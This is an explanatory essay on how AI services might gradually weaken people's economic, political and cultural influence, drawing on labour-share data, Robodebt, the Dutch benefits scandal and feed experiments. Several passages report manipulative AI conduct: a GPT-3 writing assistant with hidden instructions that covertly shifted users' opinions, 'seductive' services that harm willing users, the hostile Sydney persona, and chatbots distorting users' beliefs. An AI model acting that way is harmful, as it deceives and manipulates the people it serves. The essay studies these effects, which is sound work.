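These results don't require AI agents, because the models depend only on what AI can do and what it costs. In an economy where AI is limited to services, the few people still needed to set the tasks could earn high wages if their work was hard to replace, but everyone else would gain only if they could compete for that work.

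### What American pay and employment show so far

In the third quarter of 2026, American employees received 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total that people and companies earn from production. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. Employees aren't necessarily earning less, because their share also falls when profits grow faster than pay, as they have been doing.

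A second official measure of labour's share, which covers businesses outside farming, was at its lowest level, 52.8 per cent, in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It stood at 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). Labour's share has been falling for a long time on this measure, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe its share of American GDP as remarkably stable at around 60 per cent for over a century.

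Most of the fall in workers' share of economic output happened before generative AI existed. The share dropped by 13.4 percentage points from 1960 to mid-2026. Even if AI caused the whole decline from 57 per cent, the top of the recent range, that would be less than a third of the total. Economists disagree about the rest. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) names weaker bargaining power, earlier kinds of automation and changes in how business income is recorded, which would make part of the decline an accounting effect.

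Productivity growth doesn't suggest mass replacement either. If companies were producing the same amount with far fewer people, output per hour should be rising sharply. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts its growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1 per cent, an ordinary rate by post-war standards. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks even the surprisingly good productivity gains of recent years predate AI. AI could still be lowering labour's share of income without replacing anybody, because chip makers and cloud companies can earn large profits when data centres are built.

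Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far. But he saw signs that it was replacing people in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). IANS's *US* (2026) reports that in the same speech Barr also saw significant evidence that AI was making some workers more productive, raising demand in some sectors and creating new occupations.

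Counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is cutting jobs because of AI, and a company that stops recruiting graduates because of AI never has to announce it. Entry-level hiring is therefore a better measure, but it also falls when interest rates rise or when a company hired too many people the year before. The most convincing comparison is between junior and senior staff at the same company, in jobs that AI can do and jobs that it can't, because bad times for the company should affect all of them.

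A fall in the number of junior jobs would be consistent with the task model. Beginners usually do the routine parts of a job, such as the first draft or the simple claim, and their seniors do the parts hardest to automate. Services that take over the routine work could make seniors more valuable while leaving juniors with nothing to do. But companies need today's juniors to become their future seniors. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to invest less in skills that they think AI will soon replace, which makes the replacement more likely. An insurer that trains no one to handle simple claims may have no one who can handle difficult ones in fifteen years, and will then want a service for those too.

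The American figures are consistent with workers losing some bargaining power over several decades, mostly for reasons other than AI. They don't yet show the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios. But in those scenarios wages can keep rising until shortly before the collapse, so good figures now are not strong evidence about what comes next.

### Living on shares or state payments

If wages shrink, people could live on income from capital instead. Goldman Sachs argues that the American economy rewards ownership over labour and that most Americans own too little to benefit (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor*). According to Barr, competition could make AI cheap and widely available, so that small businesses and their customers share the gains, or a few companies could keep most of the gains for their owners.

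Owning some capital would not always make up for a family's lost wages. Suppose that the average household in a country has an income of 100, of which 60 is wages and 40 is income from capital. A family that earns the average wage but owns only a tenth of the average amount of capital gets 60 in wages and 4 from capital, a total of 64. AI then doubles the average income to 200 and cuts the labour share to 10 per cent. The family now gets 20 in wages and 18 from capital, so its income has fallen by 41 per cent to 38.

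To get back to an income of 64, the family would need about a quarter of the average capital holding instead of a tenth. But that income would give it less influence in the richer economy. The family used to spend 64 per cent as much as the average household, and to keep that ratio it would now need an income of 128, which requires 60 per cent of the average holding. Few families could save that much after their wages had fallen. They would have to buy the shares beforehand, when many would see no reason to.

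Redistribution could close the same gaps. A 16 per cent tax on all capital income, with the proceeds paid out equally, would restore the family's old income, and a 56 per cent tax would restore its old position relative to the average. These calculations ignore tax avoidance and any effect on investment. They suggest that a rich country could prevent absolute disempowerment fairly cheaply, while preventing relative disempowerment would take a far larger transfer from the people with the most money to resist it.

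Income from dividends or monthly state payments would preserve people's influence as consumers, because a café earns as much from a customer spending that money as from one spending a salary. It would not replace their bargaining power as workers, because someone who is paid without working has no work to withhold if the payer cuts the payment.

Besides universal income, Restrepo suggests that society could treat computing power as a public resource, like land or minerals, and distribute the returns. Alaska has done something similar with oil money since 1982, through a fund that pays every resident a yearly dividend. The dividend is very popular, but in 2016 the governor roughly halved it to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Residents evidently have less security than they would if they owned shares themselves.

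Norway's oil fund comes closer to giving people a say in what companies do. It owns small stakes in thousands of companies worldwide, votes at their annual meetings and refuses to invest in some industries, such as tobacco. Norwegians influence the fund through their parliament, whether or not they have jobs. Their influence as owners therefore depends on how well they can control their government.

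## Government by automated decisions

Elections are the best-known restraint on a government, but its dependence on officials and citizens also restrains it between elections. Officials have to carry out the government's orders, and they can soften, delay or refuse them. The state also needs citizens to pay taxes, do useful work and obey most laws without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. Those people come from the public, so a ruler who harms the public badly enough risks losing them.

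On the night of 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, an East German border officer, opened his crossing in Berlin to a growing crowd without his superiors' authorisation. Officials rarely defy their superiors like this. They far more often use their discretion, the freedom to judge a case, in small ways, as when a police officer lets a worried driver off with a warning.

A state that needs its citizens has a reason to serve their interests, which is a form of implicit alignment. Kulveit and colleagues trace public schooling and wider voting rights partly to states' need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. AI services would seriously weaken this incentive only if they replaced much of the work that people now do and pay tax on. Officials' discretion can also restrain the state, but it is easier to lose, and governments began removing it long before modern AI.

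### From the caseworker to the system designer

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in two parts of the Dutch state. The officials who awarded student grants used to know many applicants personally and had great freedom in deciding what to give them. They could estimate the income of a shopkeeper who kept poor accounts, give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, or refuse a student whom the head of the department had seen arriving by car.

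Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in such detail that staff only had to type in the forms. A person considered the application only if the student objected. By the time Bovens and Zouridis wrote, students were starting to enter the data themselves, so the typists' jobs were disappearing too.

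Speeding fines were automated in the same way. Until 1990 a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider why someone had been driving too fast. Cameras and a central office that collected fixed fines then replaced most of that work. A driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing used to have a chance of a lower fine, but the new law ended that.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the people who design the system. Whoever turns a law into software decides what its vague terms mean and which records to link. The designers of the student grant system, for example, built in a reading of the travel expenses rules that a court later rejected. A caseworker who misreads a rule harms only her own applicants, whereas a designer's mistake affects every applicant. But a designer can also correct the mistake for everyone at once, which is much harder with hundreds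 of caseworkers.

Bovens and Zouridis cite research showing that decisions follow the law more closely when software supports them. *Digital discretion*, Busch and Henriksen's review of 44 articles, suggests that such systems can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. A grant applicant is less exposed to an official's prejudices, but she may not find anyone with the authority to make an exception when a rule makes no sense in her case.

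### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was an attempt to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly understated their income. It began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. The royal commission that investigated it explained the method in an overview that Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints:

1. The software compared the income that people had declared to the welfare department with the income that their employers had reported to the tax office.
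2. If the figures differed, the department told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year.
4. If the average was too high for the benefit the person had received in any fortnight, the software recorded a debt, often with a 10 per cent penalty.

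The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so the averaging could produce false debts. Suppose a woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and correctly receives 500 in each. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns 2,000 in each of the next 13 fortnights. Her employer reports 26,000 for the year, which averages 1,000 a fortnight. If the rules cut her benefit by half of anything she earns above 200 a fortnight, the software calculates that she should have received only 100 in each fortnight of unemployment. It bills her for 13 × 400, or 5,200, plus a penalty of 520, although she owes nothing.

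Before Robodebt, a mismatch in the data only prompted an investigation. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The department did this for about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had said to keep them for six months. To push people online, staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that no human meaningfully intervened in calculating the debts or notifying people during the first online phase.

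The department was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to bill 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. Many had never seen the first letter because it went to an old address. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.75 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives the government's later count of victims as more than 500,000. The harm went beyond money, and newspapers reported a young man's suicide in the scheme's first months.

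Correction took years, even though the government's own lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal to cabinet mentioned neither the warning nor averaging. By January 2017 newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts, but that April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, accepted the department's assurances. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department fixed those cases and carried on with the rest, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish the rulings. In August 2018 outside solicitors drafted advice that the method was unlawful, but nobody acted on it.

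The government acted only after two recipients took it to the Federal Court in 2019. Its top legal adviser then told it that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence, and in November 2019, nearly three years after the public outcry, it stopped raising debts on that basis alone. The refunds followed a class action. The court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, and Services Australia expects some payments to begin only in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). The budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion, but SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

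### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal had more complicated causes. Since 2005 the tax office has paid parents an allowance towards childcare, and its data on them feeds a system that also pays other benefits. When the government drafted the law, its legal advisers recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the cabinet refused, essentially because it thought the office had so many payments to make that it should work like a machine.

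Officials then made the rules harsher than the law required. If a parent had missed a signature or failed to pay part of her own contribution, the office reclaimed the whole year's allowance, even though the money had already gone to the childcare provider. In 2009 a government lawyer advised that the office could reclaim less and should judge each case individually. He thought the "all or nothing" approach could also be argued for, and the office chose it. A parent whom the office considered malicious or grossly negligent also lost the right to a repayment plan based on her income. She had to repay everything within two years or risk losing her car or home.

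In 2013, the Dutch benefits office began using a risk-classification model after a gang had used false addresses to claim benefits. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, used several dozen indicators and selected suspicious applications for people to check. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and later fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that when the model selected applicants, the office suspended their benefits while it investigated them.

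Human investigators caused much of the harm directly. A special team looked for fraudulent childcare agencies, and the tax office stopped the allowances of an agency's clients as a group before examining them individually. Senior officials spoke of groups that were 80 per cent wrong and 20 per cent right, but had no figures to support this. The department that had stopped a parent's money also handled her objection, slowly and without independence from the first assessor.

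People still examined cases, but the system had removed most of their reasons and powers to be lenient. There was no hardship clause, small errors cost parents a full year's allowance, and the office had an extra €25 million for checks, which it had to earn back every year by cutting wrongly awarded benefits. This resembles Christiano's worry about measurable targets, since recovered money is easier to count than parents wrongly treated as fraudsters.

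The number of victims is disputed. The state has compensated about 44,000 people, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that insiders claim at least 20,000 of them were not victims, because the office had sent them the warning letters they said they never received. The ministry replied that nobody could establish the number without reassessing every file. Dutch News' *Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price* (2025) reports that between 2,000 and 3,000 children were taken from their homes after the office had ordered their parents to repay thousands of euros.

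Victims wrote to a minister as early as December 2013. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman condemned the treatment of several hundred families, but ministers handled this as an isolated case for almost two more years. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach from its early cases until October 2019. Parliament made the government suspend forced collection that November, and a new rule in December let the office reclaim part of an allowance instead of all of it. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

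### How much the software was to blame

Neither system was an agent. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the royal commission as saying that the Australian software followed business rules and could do nothing outside its defined actions. The software's central step was division. The Dutch model learned from data, but it only ranked applications by risk.

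Automation mainly added scale to Robodebt. The government planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years the scheme covered. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, these would have taken 43 years. The unfair rule didn't depend on the software. The 2015 trials, which relied on manual processing, also raised debts from employers' figures when people didn't respond. But compliance officers who had to telephone every recipient would have repeatedly heard that the figures were wrong. With fewer conversations, the department had fewer chances to learn this from its own staff, although it had plenty of other warnings.

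The causes are harder to separate in the Netherlands. The 2020 inquiry didn't examine the risk profiles, and its account of the group investigations describes decisions made by people. Without the model, the office would probably still have ruined many families, although perhaps not the same ones. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blames the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts. It also finds that the use of data made certain groups more likely to come under suspicion and violated their rights to privacy and equal treatment.

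These cases show that ordinary people can lose nearly all their influence over decisions about their own lives while officials keep the authority to change those decisions. Ministers and senior officials could have stopped both schemes at any time, so the cases are poor evidence that software takes power from governments.

These cases also give reason to be less optimistic about human officials. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that one senior official intentionally misled another department in 2015 while it was preparing the cabinet submission, and that another misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the proposal's development. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission attributed his failure to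 notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. Lawyers and junior staff in both countries did object, but objections are a weak restraint when superiors can ignore them and the system can run without the objectors' cooperation.

### What oil states suggest about taxes on AI profits

Kulveit and colleagues compare taxes on AI profits to oil income. Their comparison depends on a theory that low taxes make governments less accountable, partly because people who pay little tax demand less say in public spending.

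The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. States that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Ross found support for three explanations. Low taxes and generous spending reduced the pressure for accountability, oil money paid for stronger security forces, and oil wealth did little to move people into jobs that tend to make a population better educated and harder to rule.

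Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil producers differ from other countries in many ways, and some would probably have been dictatorships without oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and some results suggested that they became less so.

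In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that treating the long period as a whole hid a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments in many countries then nationalised the industry, and after that oil wealth did make a transition to democracy less likely. The political scientist Laura Paler tested the link with taxes more directly in an experiment in Indonesia, *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), and found support for it. When she led people to think of the local budget as their own tax money, they were more willing to monitor the government than people who thought of it as a windfall.

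On balance, there is fairly good evidence that oil income has helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s. This evidence gives much less reason to expect an established democracy to collapse when it gets rich without taxing its citizens. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

AI profits would resemble oil income in that a few companies could produce a great deal of revenue with few workers. But companies can move their profits abroad and, with more difficulty, their data centres, whereas an oilfield can't move. If Andersen and Ross are right that oil shields rulers mainly when the government itself controls the money, a government that taxes private AI companies might come to depend on those companies instead of on its citizens. A state that owned the AI services would be more like one that controls its oil income.

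Oil states still need people, often foreigners, to run hospitals, offices and police stations. An AI economy could be worse than an oil economy in this respect, because AI services could do much of that work too. No rich country is close to this. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes still supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, so the government has a strong interest in people having jobs.

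### Why obedience can concentrate power

Rulers have good reasons to prefer software to officials. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if the state can control them, don't take bribes, build their own power bases or challenge orders on grounds of conscience. Citizens would benefit from less bribery. But officials who challenge orders restrain whoever gives them, and the more reliably an AI service obeys, the weaker that restraint becomes.

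Automation can make an unlawful order more likely to succeed by reducing the number of officials who must cooperate. Suppose the order needs all n officials to cooperate, and each independently refuses with probability p. It then succeeds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, an order that needs 500 officials succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. If services do the rest of the work and the order needs only five officials, it succeeds about 95 per cent of the time.

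Real officials are easier to overcome than this suggests. A superior can replace someone who refuses or hand the file to a colleague, and people who see everyone else obeying tend to obey too. But refusal can also spread, and a government unsure of its first hundred officers may not dare to give the order. The calculation exaggerates both numbers, but if fewer people are needed to carry out an order, there are still fewer who could refuse it, leak it to a newspaper or testify about it later.

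Developers could design the services to refuse some requests. For example, a service that drafts detention orders could reject any order that lacks a judge's approval. But whoever controls the software can remove that rule, perhaps with the help of a handful of engineers, so this safeguard depends on who is allowed to change the rule and who would notice a change. In Bovens and Zouridis's terms, the designer would hold the discretion that used to belong to thousands of officials. If a private supplier designs the service, some of the power may go to the supplier rather than the government.

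A state that used only AI services would still need people to use physical force. A face-matching service can pick a protester out of a crowd, but an officer has to make the arrest, unless the state also uses autonomous machines, which would be agents. Services can collect money without sending an official to anyone's home. Robodebt, for example, could recover debts by reducing people's benefits or keeping their tax refunds. A government that wanted to punish opponents through their bank accounts, permits or benefits could do much of it with services alone.

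### Government uses up to 2026

Police forces already use such services. London's Metropolitan Police scanned about three million faces with live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, and reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts. The matches are far more reliable than in the force's early trials, when officers trusted many wrong ones. Better accuracy reduces wrongful stops, but it doesn't limit whose faces can be put on the watch list.

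In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance on stolen water meters and learned only afterwards that a councillor had used ChatGPT to write it. In 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a much larger plan to use AI to help write new laws, review existing ones and suggest amendments by tracking the laws' effects. Legislators who vote on AI-drafted laws have effective control only if they can recognise a bad draft and produce another.

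Benefits agencies have the longest record of automated decisions. The Dutch student grants agency, a successor to the one that Bovens and Zouridis studied, used an algorithm to select students for checks on whether they lived away from their parents, and their type of education affected their risk score. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports that the data protection authority found the practice discriminatory in November 2024. Lawyers for the Dutch state have advised that, after the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, automated risk selection by the tax office can probably count as an automated decision. In May 2026, NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

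Australia has been slow to regulate automated decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that departments publish their rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and that the government consider a body to audit such systems. The government accepted the recommendations at least in principle, but iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that it promised only to consider a legal framework and an auditing body for automated decisions. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation in March 2026, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

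## Culture shaped by recommendation, writing and conversation services

Before voters can stop a scheme like Robodebt, they have to hear about it, discuss it and decide it is unjust. This happens within culture, which Kulveit and colleagues define broadly to include beliefs, values, practices, art and the media. AI services now rank the news, suggest the next sentence of an email and answer questions about people's marriages. If these services change what people believe and want, they could also affect voting, strikes and boycotts.

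A service can influence individuals without weakening people's collective control over culture, which is their ability to notice a harmful practice, argue against it and replace it. The Chinese campaign against foot-binding is an example. For centuries parents bound their daughters' feet because they feared that no good family would accept a bride with natural feet, so no family could safely stop alone. From the 1890s reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The custom died out in much of the country within a few decades. People would lose this control if such campaigns could no longer reach or persuade enough of them.

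### Ideas and their human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and practices as variants that compete to spread, like genes. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, such as recipes or ways of settling disputes. Others are harmful and spread by exploiting people's weaknesses or forcing them to take part. Both kinds have always needed people to adopt them and pass them on. This has favoured useful ideas, because communities that hold them tend to thrive, and limited harmful ones, because an idea that ruins its community loses the people who spread it. The Shakers, for example, a religious movement that forbade sex, had several thousand American members in the mid-nineteenth century and have almost none today.

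Kulveit and colleagues concede that this protection against harmful ideas has always been imperfect. It has prevented only the most destructive ideas from lasting. Foot-binding, for example, crippled women for centuries without making their communities fail.

A simple calculation shows how services could loosen it further. Suppose 1,000 people hold a harmful belief, and each year all the believers give it up after passing it on to 80% as many others. The number of believers falls to 800, then 640, and eventually to zero. If services also write and recommend persuasive versions of the belief that win 1,000 extra believers every year, the number settles at 5,000 instead. In general, if each believer persuades *R* others on average, where *R* is less than 1, and services add *a* believers a year, the number settles at *a*/(1 − *R*).

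Tobacco companies did something similar with advertising, but they had to pay people to write and place the advertisements. AI services make this much cheaper and require fewer people who might refuse. Still, the belief in the example can last only if people hold it. A culture thoroughly hostile to people could survive only if AI systems were its audience as well as its authors, the extreme outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

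AI services can already be part of the audience for what people write. An applicant might use one to write a cover letter, and the employer might use another to summarise it. Phrases that the summariser reliably picks up will then spread among applicants, whether or not people find them clear. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of selection to favour whatever AI systems can easily process and pass on.

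Their early example is Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in a model from Meta. Sydney lasted partly because models reproduce it easily, but it became famous because people found it fascinating, so it isn't an example of culture spreading without people.

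The speed of cultural change could matter even if people remain the only audience. Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies took decades to learn to cope with spam and online radicalisation. If services can test thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory in a week, people have less time to learn to recognise one before the next arrives.

### Services that please the people they harm

In his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler calls services "seductive" if they harm people who welcome them. His examples include systems that make messages as appealing as possible without regard to truth.

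An AI service can be seductive without having a goal of its own. Suppose a video app ranks clips by how likely viewers are to finish them, and a nurse with an early shift keeps watching until two in the morning. The company counts those hours as a success and retrains the service on them, so the next version is slightly better at keeping tired people awake. The harm comes from the company's choice of measure and from the conflict between the nurse's desire to keep watching at night and her wish the next morning that she had slept.

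Seductive services are harder to control than software that raises the price of petrol, because drivers would welcome lower prices, but many viewers would object if a regulator took their feed away. People who like a service are also unlikely to boycott it. Drexler thinks that limiting seductive services raises questions of values and policy that may be intractable. Officials would have to decide when people are wrong about what is good for them, and many people would rather put up with a bad feed than give officials that power.

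### Experiments with social media feeds

During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a newest-first feed for consenting users (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But their political knowledge, positions on issues and hostility towards the other party (affective polarisation) did not change significantly.

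Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the theory that feeds trap people in echo chambers. For 23,377 Facebook users, they compared the usual feed with one that pushed down posts from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's political leaning. Such posts made up 36 per cent of what people saw in the altered feed and 54 per cent in the usual one. After up to three months they found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. The same collaboration found that showing people fewer reshared posts made no difference to their attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

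Politics may be too small a part of Facebook for the feed's ranking to matter much. Nyhan and colleagues found that political posts and news each made up only about 7 per cent of what the typical user saw. Any effect might also have happened before the experiments began, because both changed the feed of people who had already used it for years.

A later experiment on X supports the second explanation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the platform's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among users who started on the chronological feed, those switched to the algorithmic one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable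 and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Among users who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect.

The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who saw them began to follow conservative activists. They kept following those accounts after the algorithm was switched off, which helps explain why switching it off had so little effect. Switching the algorithm on or off did not significantly change which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

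These results conflict less than they seem. Switching the algorithm on moved people by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index of political attitudes, enough to turn an even split of opinion into roughly 55 to 45. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 or more, so they might have missed a slightly smaller one. The X result also comes from the quarter of users who had been on the chronological feed, which was not the default, so those users may not be typical.

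Selectively changing what a feed shows can affect partisan hostility. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find hostile partisan posts in the X feeds of 1,256 people and moved them up or down for ten days. The change affected how participants felt about the other party, and seeing more of the posts immediately made people sadder and angrier. The experiment used a browser extension and didn't need X's cooperation. Users could in principle choose their own ranking service in the same way, which would give them back some control from the platform.

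All these experiments compare individuals who live in the same culture, so they can't detect a change that affects everyone. If newspapers write angrier headlines because feeds promote them, people with a chronological feed read the same headlines as everyone else, and the comparison shows no difference. The null results are therefore good evidence that a few months of a different ranking barely change most people's politics, but weak evidence about whether feeds have changed politics as a whole. To find that out, researchers would have to compare whole communities with and without the feeds.

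### Writing assistants that suggest an opinion

Unlike a feed, which selects from what people have already said, a writing assistant can affect what they say. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* tested this in 2023 with 1,506 Americans, who wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early language model that had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

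*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports that people who wrote about social media with an AI assistant that favoured one side were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote alone. They wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves, so they weren't merely accepting the assistant's text to save time. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those without an assistant. Most participants considered the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

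Members of the same research group have since run a larger experiment with more than 2,500 people, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. Participants wrote about social issues such as standardised testing, and some saw deliberately biased suggestions. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that participants' views moved towards the suggestions even if they used none of the text. Warning them about the bias, before or after, did not help.

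In 2023, a single hidden instruction wasn't enough to produce the bias, because GPT-3 tended to continue in whatever direction a determined writer had taken. The researchers had to repeat the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An assistant without such instructions might reinforce people's opinions more often than it changes them. The survey also came soon after the writing, so the shift in opinion may have faded later.

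The experiments show influence on individuals, but so many people use these services that the effect could be collective. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) estimates that hundreds of millions of people draft or refine text with AI. The shift in the 2023 survey was about 0.2 standard deviations. If everyone in an evenly divided country used an assistant with the same slant, and the shift lasted, opinion would split 58 to 42. If the assistants leaned in different directions, the shifts would largely cancel out. If a company chose the slant, its managers would gain influence and everyone else would lose it. A slant that arose by accident from the training data would be closer to a loss of control by everybody, at least until somebody noticed it.

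### Whether AI makes writing more alike

Studies of similarity between texts come closer to measuring effects on culture as a whole, because they compare the work of a whole group. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, gave some short-story writers access to ideas from a language model. Readers judged the resulting stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But these stories were more similar to each other than stories written without AI.

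Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, and it resembles the example of the 100 firms. Each writer gains from using the ideas, but readers as a group get less varied stories. No writer alone can restore the variety by refusing the ideas, because one unusual story makes little difference to the whole.

Other kinds of writing show the same pattern. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with one tuned with human feedback. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) notes that essays by different people became less diverse with the tuned model. It also cites an analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made the writing simpler and more uniform without changing the core content.

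Competition between AI companies may not prevent writing from becoming more uniform. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that people's writing converges in style even when they use models from different companies. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) reports that AI can also shift culturally distinct ways of writing towards the styles that a model represents most strongly. If later models train on these more uniform texts, their output may become even more uniform.

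Culture can become more uniform without people losing control of it. Printing standardised spelling, for example, and few people want the old variety back. Variety matters because people can replace a bad idea only if somebody has thought of a better one and put it into words. The studies show that AI can narrow the range of stories and essays, but nobody has shown that it leaves a society with too few dissenters. A reformer can argue for a new idea in an unoriginal style, and an AI assistant might help her write a pamphlet that more people finish.

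### What people ask chatbots to decide

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, and two others helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

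They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, or write a public comment for her that misstates her view. By this definition, losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering, since someone who can navigate by GPS but not by the stars still gets where she wants to go.

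A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI model rated this potential in each conversation from none to severe, and in a test over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The most common type of severe potential was for distorting a user's picture of reality, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

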